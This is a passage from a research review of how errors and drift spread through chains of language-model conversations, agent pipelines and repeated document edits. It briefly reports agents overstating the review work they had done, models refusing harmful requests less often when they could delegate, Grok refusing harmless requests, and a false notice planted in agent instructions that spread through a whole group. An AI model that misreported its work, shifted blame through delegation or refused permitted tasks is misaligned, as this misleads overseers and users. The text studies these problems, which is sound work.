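Another forum post, *Mapping LLM attractor states*, used stored chats between people and chatbots instead. DeepSeek V3 read each of a thousand chats and described what it was "feeling", and its answers fell into five clusters. Because no models talked to each other, the clusters do not show where a conversation between models would end. They also partly reflect the content of the chats. About a fifth of the chats were close to pornographic, and one cluster was "sensual".

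### Do models have endpoints of their own?

Ko and Geiping studied conversations with a set subject. They chose 20 contested topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty, and ran 20-turn discussions in which one speaker received arguments for a proposal and the other arguments against it. They paired each model with a copy of itself and also ran 17 pairings of different models.

They converted every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. A model's endpoint region consists of its last replies to its own copy on all the topics. To check whether these regions were separate, Ko and Geiping calculated a score for each model A:

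S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's last replies from their centre. The numerator, d²(A, B), is the average squared distance between one of A's last replies and one of B's, where B is the other model that makes this distance smallest. Ko and Geiping took a score above 1 to mean that a model's region was separate from its nearest neighbour's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

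But the score cannot fall below 1. If D is the distance between the centres of the two regions, then

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

so that S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²)/W(A). Two models with exactly the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Nemotron's nearest neighbour was Gemini, whose last replies were much more alike. The centre of Gemini's region was closer to Nemotron's centre than a typical Nemotron reply was.

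Other results are better evidence that the models differ. When the researchers repeated selected conversations with new random seeds, the last replies ended in similar regions. The models also moved apart when both speakers were neutral "discussants", so the assigned sides did not create the differences. A separate clustering score was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones. This is low, but higher than random labels would produce.

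There is less evidence that different topics led a model to the same place. The embeddings for different topics ended closer together than they began for only three of the eight models, and further apart for the other five. The regions are therefore broad, and "attractor" fits them less well than it fits Opus 4's spiritual ending.

### Which model changes the other?

When two different models talked to each other, their last replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. The replies of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 per cent closer, but those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini were no closer.

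Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along a line from its own usual endpoint on a topic to its partner's. A pull of 0 meant the model ended at its own usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 meant it reached its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Haiku moved less than each of its five partners, though the difference between it and Qwen 3.5 was too small to be sure of.

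Part of this pull may be an artefact. Suppose a model talks to its own copy twice about zoos. Its last reply in the first conversation may, by chance, be unusual for that model. Its last reply in the second is then likely to be more typical, which on average also brings it nearer to any other model's endpoint. The formula would count this as a pull even though no other model took part. The effect is larger for models whose replies vary a lot from one run to the next.

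If models whose replies vary more across topics also vary more between runs, this makes the result for GPT-4.1 nano less certain, since its last replies were the second most varied of all. It also had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell whether other models would change it as much. The result for Haiku is more convincing, because it moved least even though its replies were also quite varied, which should have increased its pull. Gemini had a pull of 0.54 even though its replies varied least.

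Haiku also changed how its partners wrote. Another model scored the replies for several traits, and Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. Its partners did this more often with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Models that praised their partners a lot also tended to make those partners more flattering. These results resemble those from Navarro and colleagues' simulated chains, in which the members with the strongest expectations had the most influence, but Ko and Geiping did not measure how strongly each model held its views.

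### Why do the conversations end this way?

One explanation is that the models amplify small biases. If each model replies slightly more warmly than the message it answers, the warmth builds up. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes this explanation and compares the conversations to chains of AI-generated pictures, each made from the last, in which small tendencies grow into caricature.

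The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the fish whose widths everyone slightly underestimated. If each reply keeps 95 per cent of the previous message's warmth and adds one point, warmth that starts at zero reaches about 6 points after seven turns and 16 after thirty, and levels off at 20. That would fit Anthropic's finding that copies which could leave after a few turns usually did not reach the spiritual stage.

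Amplification of a bias doesn't explain why one model's conversations end in Sanskrit and another's in system design. To explain that, researchers would have to measure the bias in each model's single replies and use it to predict the ending. Inferring the bias from the ending makes the explanation circular, as in Bartlett's account of the drawing of an owl that became a cat.

A model may drift even without a partner that reflects its bias, by building on its own earlier messages. In another of Anthropic's tests, a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". The model invented increasingly elaborate serial stories for 50 to 100 turns, and then its replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi".

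A second explanation is persona drift. Developers train a model to behave as a helpful assistant, and this character may weaken when no user needs help. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who identified a direction in models' internal activity along which the models drift from the assistant character during long conversations. This drift was most noticeable when the conversation turned to the model itself or involved a vulnerable user.

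This could explain why talk about an AI's own nature so often comes before the strangest endings. But leaving the assistant character does not determine what replaces it, and in some endings the models don't seem to leave it. For example, two copies of Mythos Preview that keep thanking each other and trying to say goodbye are still behaving like polite assistants.

The setup also matters. In most of these experiments, the models had no task, were told they were free and had no way to leave. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models received a starting sentence but no instructions, and many of their conversations became repetitive. The researchers limited each reply to 50 tokens, so messages often broke off mid-sentence, which may have changed the pattern. Repetition can also arise without conversation, as it did when models paraphrased their own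 sentences.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the spiritual ending comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself and does not depend on a particular model or prompt. Their experiment cannot show this, because the main conversations all used the same prompt and began with "Hello!", and three of the seven models mostly avoided the ending.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best evidence that the model matters too, because it tended to comment on the conversation itself under quite different instructions. Anthropic found that it did so in half of its free conversations, more than any other Claude model in the test. It also did so more than any other model in Ko and Geiping's policy debates. With Lopez-Sola's prompt, it mostly stayed out of the spiritual phases.

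### Style, stance and fact

These endings mostly concern style, topic and stance, so they are weak evidence about factual error. No one can check whether two copies of Claude share a collective consciousness, and an exchange of emojis contains no factual claim to check.

Ko and Geiping ran debates that come closer to questions of fact. After each turn, they asked the models to rate their agreement with statements such as "Tuition-free college would help decrease student debt" from 1 to 5. When neither speaker had an assigned side, the models settled at different levels of support. When the speakers had assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. The results were very similar when the models rated how correct a statement was instead of how much they agreed with it.

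The debates also became friendlier and more confident. Between the first and last three turns, the average score for agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the score for hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. The models had no new evidence, so a reader can't use their added confidence to judge who was right. It also isn't evidence that their claims had become less accurate.

A conversation can still affect what a model does next. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations in the models' context and then sent them harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and biology. The models responded safely more often than they did without the conversations, except for the Claude models, which already almost always responded safely. The increase was larger after conversations with a spiritual ending, but these came mostly from different models than the other conversations. With DeepSeek,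 a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the increase. Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests when it had a conversation in context.

One could test for factual error by asking the models questions with known answers before and after a free conversation. A control group would read an equally long text on an unrelated subject, since a long context might itself lower accuracy.

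## How do errors travel through agent pipelines, and what stops them?

Pipelines usually produce claims that someone can check, such as a company's costs, so their errors are easier to trace than errors in a free conversation. Singh and Pawar planted errors at the start of their four-agent financial pipeline and looked for them after every stage. They used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about company filings with expert answers. Once the researcher agent had extracted the figures, a program falsified two or three of them per question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The false Boeing figure in the paper's example is 13 per cent too high, so the experiment tested larger errors than that one.

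### From a raw figure to an approved report

Singh and Pawar distinguish four forms that an error takes as it moves through a pipeline: a raw fact, a derived number, a narrative and, once the reviewer has approved the text, an invisible error. The false Boeing figure, for instance, became a percentage rise and then part of a story about supply chains.

To find out whether errors really become harder to spot, they applied two detectors to each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without knowing the right answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values. The detectors flagged these shares of the planted errors:

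| Output of | GPT-4o | Comparison program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst converted raw figures into changes and ratios. The reviewer made almost no difference. Neither detector flagged 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 per cent) in the final reports, and Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving completely undetected. Some may not have survived, because a detector also finds nothing when the writer has left the figure out.

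Stronger models catch more errors but still miss some. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five models tested, flagged 87 per cent of the errors in the researcher's output, while Llama 3 70B flagged 51 per cent. The models caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts. Without the filing, costs of $71 billion look as plausible as costs of $63 billion.

### Checks at each handover

In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four roles. The pipeline ran with no checks, with a check on the final report, or with a check at each of the three handovers. The checker was again a program that compared figures with reference values. When it found an error at a handover, it passed a correction to the next agent.

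Without checks, 60.7 per cent of the false figures remained in the final report. The share was 58.4 per cent with the final check and 16.2 per cent with checks at the handovers. Twenty per cent of reports were free of planted errors with the final check, compared with 69 per cent with the handover checks.

These survival rates and the 23.7 per cent from the first experiment measure different things, so they don't conflict. A false figure survives if it is still in the report, even if a detector would find it at once. The 23.7 per cent is the share of errors that neither detector flagged, whether or not the figure was still there. The two experiments also used different models, so subtracting one number from the other would be meaningless.

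Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison can't quite support this, because the final check could only flag errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. Its advantage of 2.3 points over no check is therefore presumably chance. A final check that could send the report back might have done much better, since the comparison program in the first experiment still flagged 67 per cent of the errors at the last stage. Early checks do have an advantage, though, because someone can compare a raw figure directly with the filing before any later conclusions depend on it.

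The paper also reports an "escape rate" for each handover, which is the share of the original 346 errors that the check there failed to catch. The rate is 24.6 per cent after the researcher, 48.3 per cent after the analyst and 89.3 per cent after the writer. Singh and Pawar take the last figure to mean that an error is almost beyond recovery once it is part of a narrative. But the rates also count errors that had already disappeared. Only about 85 false figures were still in the writer's text, and the third check caught 37 of them, so about 56 per cent of the remaining errors escaped.

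The first check was far from sufficient by itself, although the paper advises investing there first. It flagged 75 per cent of the errors, but 70 per cent of the false figures still appeared in the analyst's text, compared with 92 per cent in the pipeline without checks. The analyst may have mentioned some of the false figures only to correct them. After the second check, the writer's text contained 25 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent without checks. An agent that receives a correction doesn't always use it, so a later check can be worthwhile even if it finds few new errors.

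Reports with handover checks scored slightly lower on internal consistency, but the difference may be due to chance. An evaluator that looked only at consistency gave them 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for reports with no checks and 4.44 for reports with a final check. The final check changed nothing, so the 0.28 gap between the last two scores gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. That is more than the 0.23 gap between handover checks and no checks. A clearer problem was that for 87 of the 266 errors caught, the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it with the correct one.

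### Errors that shrink along the way

Singh and Pawar followed only the errors they had planted. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) scored every claim in each answer, so their measure can show errors shrinking as well as growing. Chains of two or three agents wrote about ten topics, from photosynthesis to black holes, and each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. An answer's hallucination score H runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when reference facts and a judge model give its claims less support. The amplification factor compares the ends of the chain:

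A = H(last answer) / H(first answer)

The factor was 0.84 for chains of two agents and 0.64 for chains of three, with 250 chains of each length. A value below 1 means the errors shrank.

But factual accuracy also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. To see why, Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next. They found that 35 per cent of the claims were corrected and 19 per cent became more accurate, while 7 per cent got worse. Another 15 per cent disappeared or changed from right to wrong. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score but adds no accurate information.

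The choice of models explains part of the improvement. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the first agents' average, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the third agents' average. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first and Llama last, and Llama may score lower regardless of position. When the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 and those that ended with Llama about 0.27. GPT-5.3 had scored 0.42 in first position, so roughly 0.09 of the total fall from 0.42 to 0.27 came from having earlier answers to work with and 0.06 from the change of model.

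The two pipelines also differ in how much a later agent's training could help it catch errors. A model can detect a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but it is unlikely to have learned one company's costs in a particular year. Even on general topics, a single model with retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain (about 0.80 versus 0.77).

### When a whole group adopts a falsehood

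In many systems, agents exchange messages over several rounds instead of passing work in one direction. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how one false claim spreads through such a group in *From Spark to Fire*. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, and S(t) the average over all the agents. The group has reached a false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. The probability changes from round to round as follows:

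sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here β is the chance that a message from an agent holding the claim passes it on, δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, and the product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. For groups where all agents talk to one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, an agent that reads messages from three others adopts the claim with probability 0.37 if one of them holds it, 0.60 if two do and 0.75 if all three do. The formula treats each message as an independent chance of persuasion, even if all three agents got the claim from the same source.

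A claim that few agents hold will at first spread if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius, a number that depends on which agents read which others. If every agent reads three others, ρ is 3 and βρ is 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. In a strictly one-way pipeline ρ is zero, so the rule never predicts growth, even though an error can still pass down the line to every agent. The rule is therefore useful only for groups in which messages can return to their sender.

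Xie and colleagues tested six common frameworks for building groups of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even when some were reviewers. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, the adoption rate was 100 per cent when the claim was planted with the coordinator, but only 10 per cent in one and 16 per cent in the other when it was planted with a worker.

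The agents had little reason to doubt the notice, and following instructions is normally the right thing to do. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a group spreads a claim it can't check, and doesn't show that discussion turns a doubtful claim into a certainty. Xie and colleagues also argue that a false consensus becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, but their evidence is the number of rounds affected before someone intervenes, which has to be larger when the intervention comes later.

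Their remedy is a program that checks messages as they pass between agents. It splits each message into single claims, blocks those that contradict claims it has already confirmed, and can look up external evidence for uncertain ones. This kept the planted claim out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

Agents may also trust an inherited conclusion even when they have evidence of their own. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters received the evidence for a task together with an outdated conclusion. Their reliance on that conclusion ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The larger of these models mostly avoided the mistake if they also received an up-to-date note that the evidence supported. A handover should therefore include newer findings alongside the old ones or in place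 of them. Models much larger than those tested may be less easily misled.

### Damage to documents over many edits

Errors can build up even when nobody plants any. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on document editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The benchmark pairs each instruction with one that reverses it, which avoids the need to write a correct answer for every edit. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and a new session then merges the files into one list ordered by date. A perfect model would return the original document.

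Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. After every round trip, a program written for that type of document compared the result with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20. Listing the ingredients in a different order cost nothing, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered the score considerably. Some of the average scores, out of 100, were:

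| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

The three best models lost about 25 per cent on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but very differently after twenty, so short tests are poor predictors of performance over long use. Python code was the only field in which most models kept at least 98 per cent. Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 for those of about 10,000. Giving models tools for running code and editing files didn't help, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic setup.

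Individual documents mostly stayed almost intact until they lost ten points or more in a single round trip, even though the averages suggest steady decay. These sudden drops accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones kept it but introduced errors, which a reader is less likely to notice than missing text.

A round trip can't show which of the two edits went wrong. Its scores may also be slightly too high, because a model that does only part of a task has less to undo. A model that judged a sample rated about one step in six as only partly done. On the other hand, nobody looked at the document between edits, as a careful user would.

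The 25 per cent figure is probably out of date. The newest GPT model in the test dates from March 2026, and scores for later models do not seem to have appeared. The final score rose from 15 to 72 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

### Random damage or a pull towards the expected?

A damaged document may have drifted towards what models expect, or it may have accumulated random errors. We can't tell which from these four studies. Singh and Pawar chose their false figures at random, and Xie and colleagues planted a claim of their own. Jamshidi and colleagues measured how well the facts supported an answer, and Laban and colleagues measured how closely a document resembled the original, but neither group examined what the errors had in common.

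The sudden failures in DELEGATE-52 look more like accidents than the result of a steady pull, but they don't rule one out. The clerks who turned Smyth into Smith also changed the name in a single step, and their expectations still determined the spelling at the end of the chain.

Repeated runs would help. Suppose a recipe calls for an unusual 350 grams of sugar, and a model edits it through many separate chains. The error in the final amounts then has two parts:

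average squared error = (average change)² + variance

If the final amounts average 230 grams with a standard deviation of 20, the squared shift from the original 350 grams is 14,400 and the variance is only 400, so nearly all of the error is a shift that the chains share. If they average 350 with a standard deviation of 120, the error is random. Testing whether a shared shift leads towards an expected amount would also require a recipe that starts with too little sugar, just as a retelling chain needs several starting texts. DELEGATE-52 already includes recipes, so someone could adapt it for this test.

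Comparing two separate runs will expose most random damage, which rarely repeats across runs, but not a shared shift, which puts much the same mistake in both.

### Work held to a proof checker

Long multi-agent projects can remain reliable. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by a single researcher, produced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could verify in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. The agents finished a computer-checked version in 24 days and found mistakes in the published arguments, mostly small ones, so the finished proof was more reliable than the material they started from.

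A checker can stop errors from accumulating over a long proof. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and agents get each one right 99.9 per cent of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If a checker rejects every faulty step, agents only have to retry the steps they get wrong. Even agents that succeed half the time would need an average of two attempts per step.

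The checker confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written in the formal language. It can't check whether the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, so somebody has to read them, though they are usually much shorter than the proof.

Few pipelines have a check that covers so much. In the Boeing example, a program could check the cost figure against the filing, but it had nothing to check the writer's claim about supply chains against. Correcting the number might leave the invented explanation in place.

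### Whose job is it to check?

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) found that four of six models refused harmful requests much less often when they could pass the task to a subordinate. Qwen's rate of full refusal fell from 57 to 18 per cent and DeepSeek's from 41 to 10.

Agents working alone can also overstate what they have checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of documents to review. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left a review incomplete, they explicitly overstated their work in 24 of 43 runs with sub-agents and in 63 of 85 runs without. The agents chose whether to delegate, so the lower rate with sub-agents may reflect the kind of task. Overstatements were common enough in both groups that the next agent in a pipeline would need a record of which files its predecessor had opened, not just its claim to have read them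 all.

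## When is the endpoint true, and when is it plausible but false?

If a chain returns to the answer its models are most likely to give, it ends in the truth when that answer is correct and in a plausible falsehood when it isn't. The same loop can therefore make some claims more accurate and others less accurate.

### Typical truths survive and surprising ones disappear

In the model of remembered widths, with λ at 0.8 and widths measured in standard deviations from the expected width, someone who reported exactly what they saw would have an average squared error of 0.25, the variance of the noise in perception. Relying partly on the prior lowers the average over all fish to 0.20. The average error falls for fish within 1.5 standard deviations of the expected width, about 87 per cent of them, but rises for the rest. For a fish two standard deviations wider than expected, it rises from 0.25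 to 0.32.

After one pass, this fish is on average only 1.6 standard deviations wider than expected, and after ten passes about 0.2, so it now looks like any other fish. A fish that started at the expected width also comes out looking ordinary, but for that fish the result is accurate.

Repetition removes even the average gain. If each person passes on their best estimate and the next person sees it with fresh noise, the average squared error over all fish is 0.20 after one pass, 0.39 after two and more than 1 from the seventh pass on. Someone who never looked at a fish and always gave the expected width would have an error of exactly 1. If ten people each looked at the original fish, the average of what they saw would have an error of 0.025.

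Imperfect communication can have the same effect as a prior. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, simulated chains of 20 learners who estimated the probabilities of three outcomes. Each learner made one new observation and passed on its belief through a channel of limited capacity. When capacity was very low, each learner received a belief centred on equal probabilities, whatever the previous learner believed. The chains still did better than a single learner when the true probabilities were 50, 25 and 25 per cent, but the same channel made them much worse when the probabilities were 90, 5 and 5 per cent. Prystawski and colleagues point out that the distortion helps only if the truth is near the point towards which the channel distorts beliefs.

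### Chains that ended near the truth

People's expectations about everyday quantities are often accurate. *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) asked 35 people the kinds of question that Zhu and Griffiths later put to GPT-4, and linked the answers into chains in the same way. Each person worked through eight chains of 20 questions, with questions from different chains mixed together. The chains started from five different values, but after at most four questions the starting value no longer made a detectable difference.

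The last ten answers in each chain often resembled the real distributions. Life spans roughly formed a bell curve, while film takings were mostly small with a few huge ones. The researchers calculated how someone who knew the real distributions would have answered the same questions. Matching points of the two distributions typically differed by about 7 years for life spans, 3 years for pharaohs' reigns and 11 minutes for films' running times. Tiredness or a preference for easy numbers cannot explain the results, because the same people reached quite different distributions in chains that ran side by side.

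These chains recovered the approximate distribution of men's lifespans, but such a chain could not preserve the fact that one particular man died at 30.

Language models can also move towards the truth, at least on well-known questions. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten copies of GPT-3.5 different biographies and opinions about a claim, for example that global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. Across 15 topics, the agents' opinions started evenly spread from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They ended at an average of −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones, even though some agents were playing people who denied the facts.

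These averages combine a pull towards the truth with a general tendency to disagree. If the pull is T and the tendency is b, then T + b = 0.52 for true claims and −T + b = −1.33 for false ones, which gives a T of about 0.93 and a b of about −0.41. When all ten agents began with the wrong view of global warming, the tendency to disagree made their final view depend on how the claim was worded. Agents that began by believing it was a hoax ended at −1.3, rejecting the hoax claim, while agents that began by denying it was real ended at −1.2, still denying it.

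Agents that only repeated their opinions, without talking to one another, also tended to move towards the truth, so the discussion did not uncover it. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the agents were returning to a bias built into the model, which is correct on topics such as whether the sky is blue. A later study, *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), found that groups from some model families moved outside their initial range of opinions towards an "anchor" of their own, which could be true or false.

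### Errors that many models share

A model learns its expectations largely from human text, including its mistakes. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that training can amplify common misconceptions and that models do worse on facts that seldom appear in the training text. The two problems can reinforce each other, because when the correct answer is rare in the training text, a popular error is often more common there. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) explains that TruthfulQA, a well-known test, consists of questions that tend to elicit such errors.

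A chain of different models may fail to correct a mistake if the models tend to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models made the same mistakes in two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

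Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right and their errors are independent and random, they would agree on about 81 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3). If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

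Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula Batra and colleagues used, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent voters. Adjusting for how hard smaller models found each question barely changed the correlation among leading models.

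In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. But the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible.

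On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

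Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and such questions account for a growing share of recorded errors as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four of its models got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong, and lists flaws in the questions as one possible reason.

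*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) raises the further objection that models may choose the same wrong option only because it is the most attractive one. This objection matters less here than it does for judging whether two models are unusually alike, because an attractive wrong answer is the kind of plausible falsehood a chain might settle on, and replacing one model with another would not remove its appeal.

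All these studies measured single answers, so they show where a chain would go wrong if it returned to its members' expectations, but not that real chains do this. A chain can also end in a falsehood that its members did not expect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that the small open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context lowered its accuracy on them to 34 per cent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read other agents' messages that named Jacob Palis. A return to the model's original expectation would have corrected this error.

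### Why most chain studies cannot settle the question

Many studies of model chains measure how similar the last text is to the first, how positive it sounds or how much the models agree. None of these measures shows whether the text is true. Other studies, such as Mohamed and colleagues' work on translations, compare the last text with the original to check whether the chain preserved it, but a chain that preserves a false original gets a perfect score.

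Studies of self-critique and debate use questions with known answers, but they usually report only overall accuracy, which can hide the loss of true answers that the model doesn't expect. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model expects the true answer to 80 of them and the false answer to the other 20, and it starts with 60 per cent right on both groups. In each round, 5 per cent of its unexpected answers change to the expected one and 1 per cent of its expected answers change the other way. Over many rounds, the share of expected answers approaches 5/6 in both groups. Accuracy therefore rises from 60 to 83 per cent on the 80 questions and falls from 60 to 17 per cent on the 20. The loop still seems to help, because overall accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

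A language model used as the judge may also share the error. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A judge without an answer key gets those 60 right but is wrong on 20 of the other 40, and on 12 of those it gives the same wrong answer as the model. If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, it will mark 72 answers as correct. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation whenever a judge assessed a less accurate model. Goel and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those by Llama 3.1 70B. In a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Llama got 51 per cent right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41 per cent. Across nine judges, the scores a judge gave to models correlated with their similarity to the judge, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (0.35 to 0.65). If a chain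 drifts towards a misconception that the judge shares, the judge will record an improvement.

### An experiment that could decide

The closest study is Liu (2026), *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. It uses 56 small text games with hidden rules, so the researcher can check every statement about them. In each chain, eight agents played one life each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. For all six models, the chains learned less than a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything.

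The later notes by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stated about half of a game's rules correctly and 4 to 6 per cent wrongly, and left out the rest. But once a note contained a wrong rule, the next one repeated it 49 to 60 per cent of the time and corrected it only 16 to 20 per cent. In the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost most, false claims made up 18 per cent of the notes and true general rules 16 per cent, while most of the remaining text described what had happened in a single game. When the writers could also read the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same length stated about twice as many rules correctly in the games where Liu graded them.

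These games cannot reveal a pull towards the expected, because Liu gave everything invented names so that the models could not draw on their training. A version with meaningful names could test for it. For example, a button marked "start" could start the machine in half of the games and stop it in the other half. The two rules would be equally simple, but only the first would be expected.

A similar experiment could use facts about the world, starting with Xu and colleagues' 2,000 questions, each of which has a plausible false alternative. Before running any chains, the researchers would ask the model each question many times in separate conversations to find the answer it gives most often. They would check the answer key against documents, then match questions the model usually answers correctly with similar ones it usually answers falsely. They would keep the instructions the same, since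 asking for accuracy can change the result. A program or a person with the answer key would score the answers.

The questions on which the model expects a falsehood would be the most informative. Each would need several chains with different starting answers:

| Starting answer | If the loop moves towards the truth | If it returns to expectations | If it only adds random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
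| The surprising truth | Stays true | Becomes the expected falsehood | Scatters over many answers |
| The expected falsehood | Becomes true | Stays false | Scatters about as fast |
| An unexpected falsehood | Becomes true | Becomes the expected falsehood | Scatters about as fast |

The researchers would also need to compare each chain with an equal number of separate rewrites of the original, to see how much of the damage comes from rewriting the previous output each time. Suppose a model turns a surprising truth into the expected falsehood in 5 per cent of its rewrites and never changes it back. Of twenty separate rewrites, about one would be wrong, and a majority vote among them would almost certainly give the truth. A chain of twenty rewrites would end with the truth only about 36 per cent of the time.

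## What does this imply for recursive oversight?

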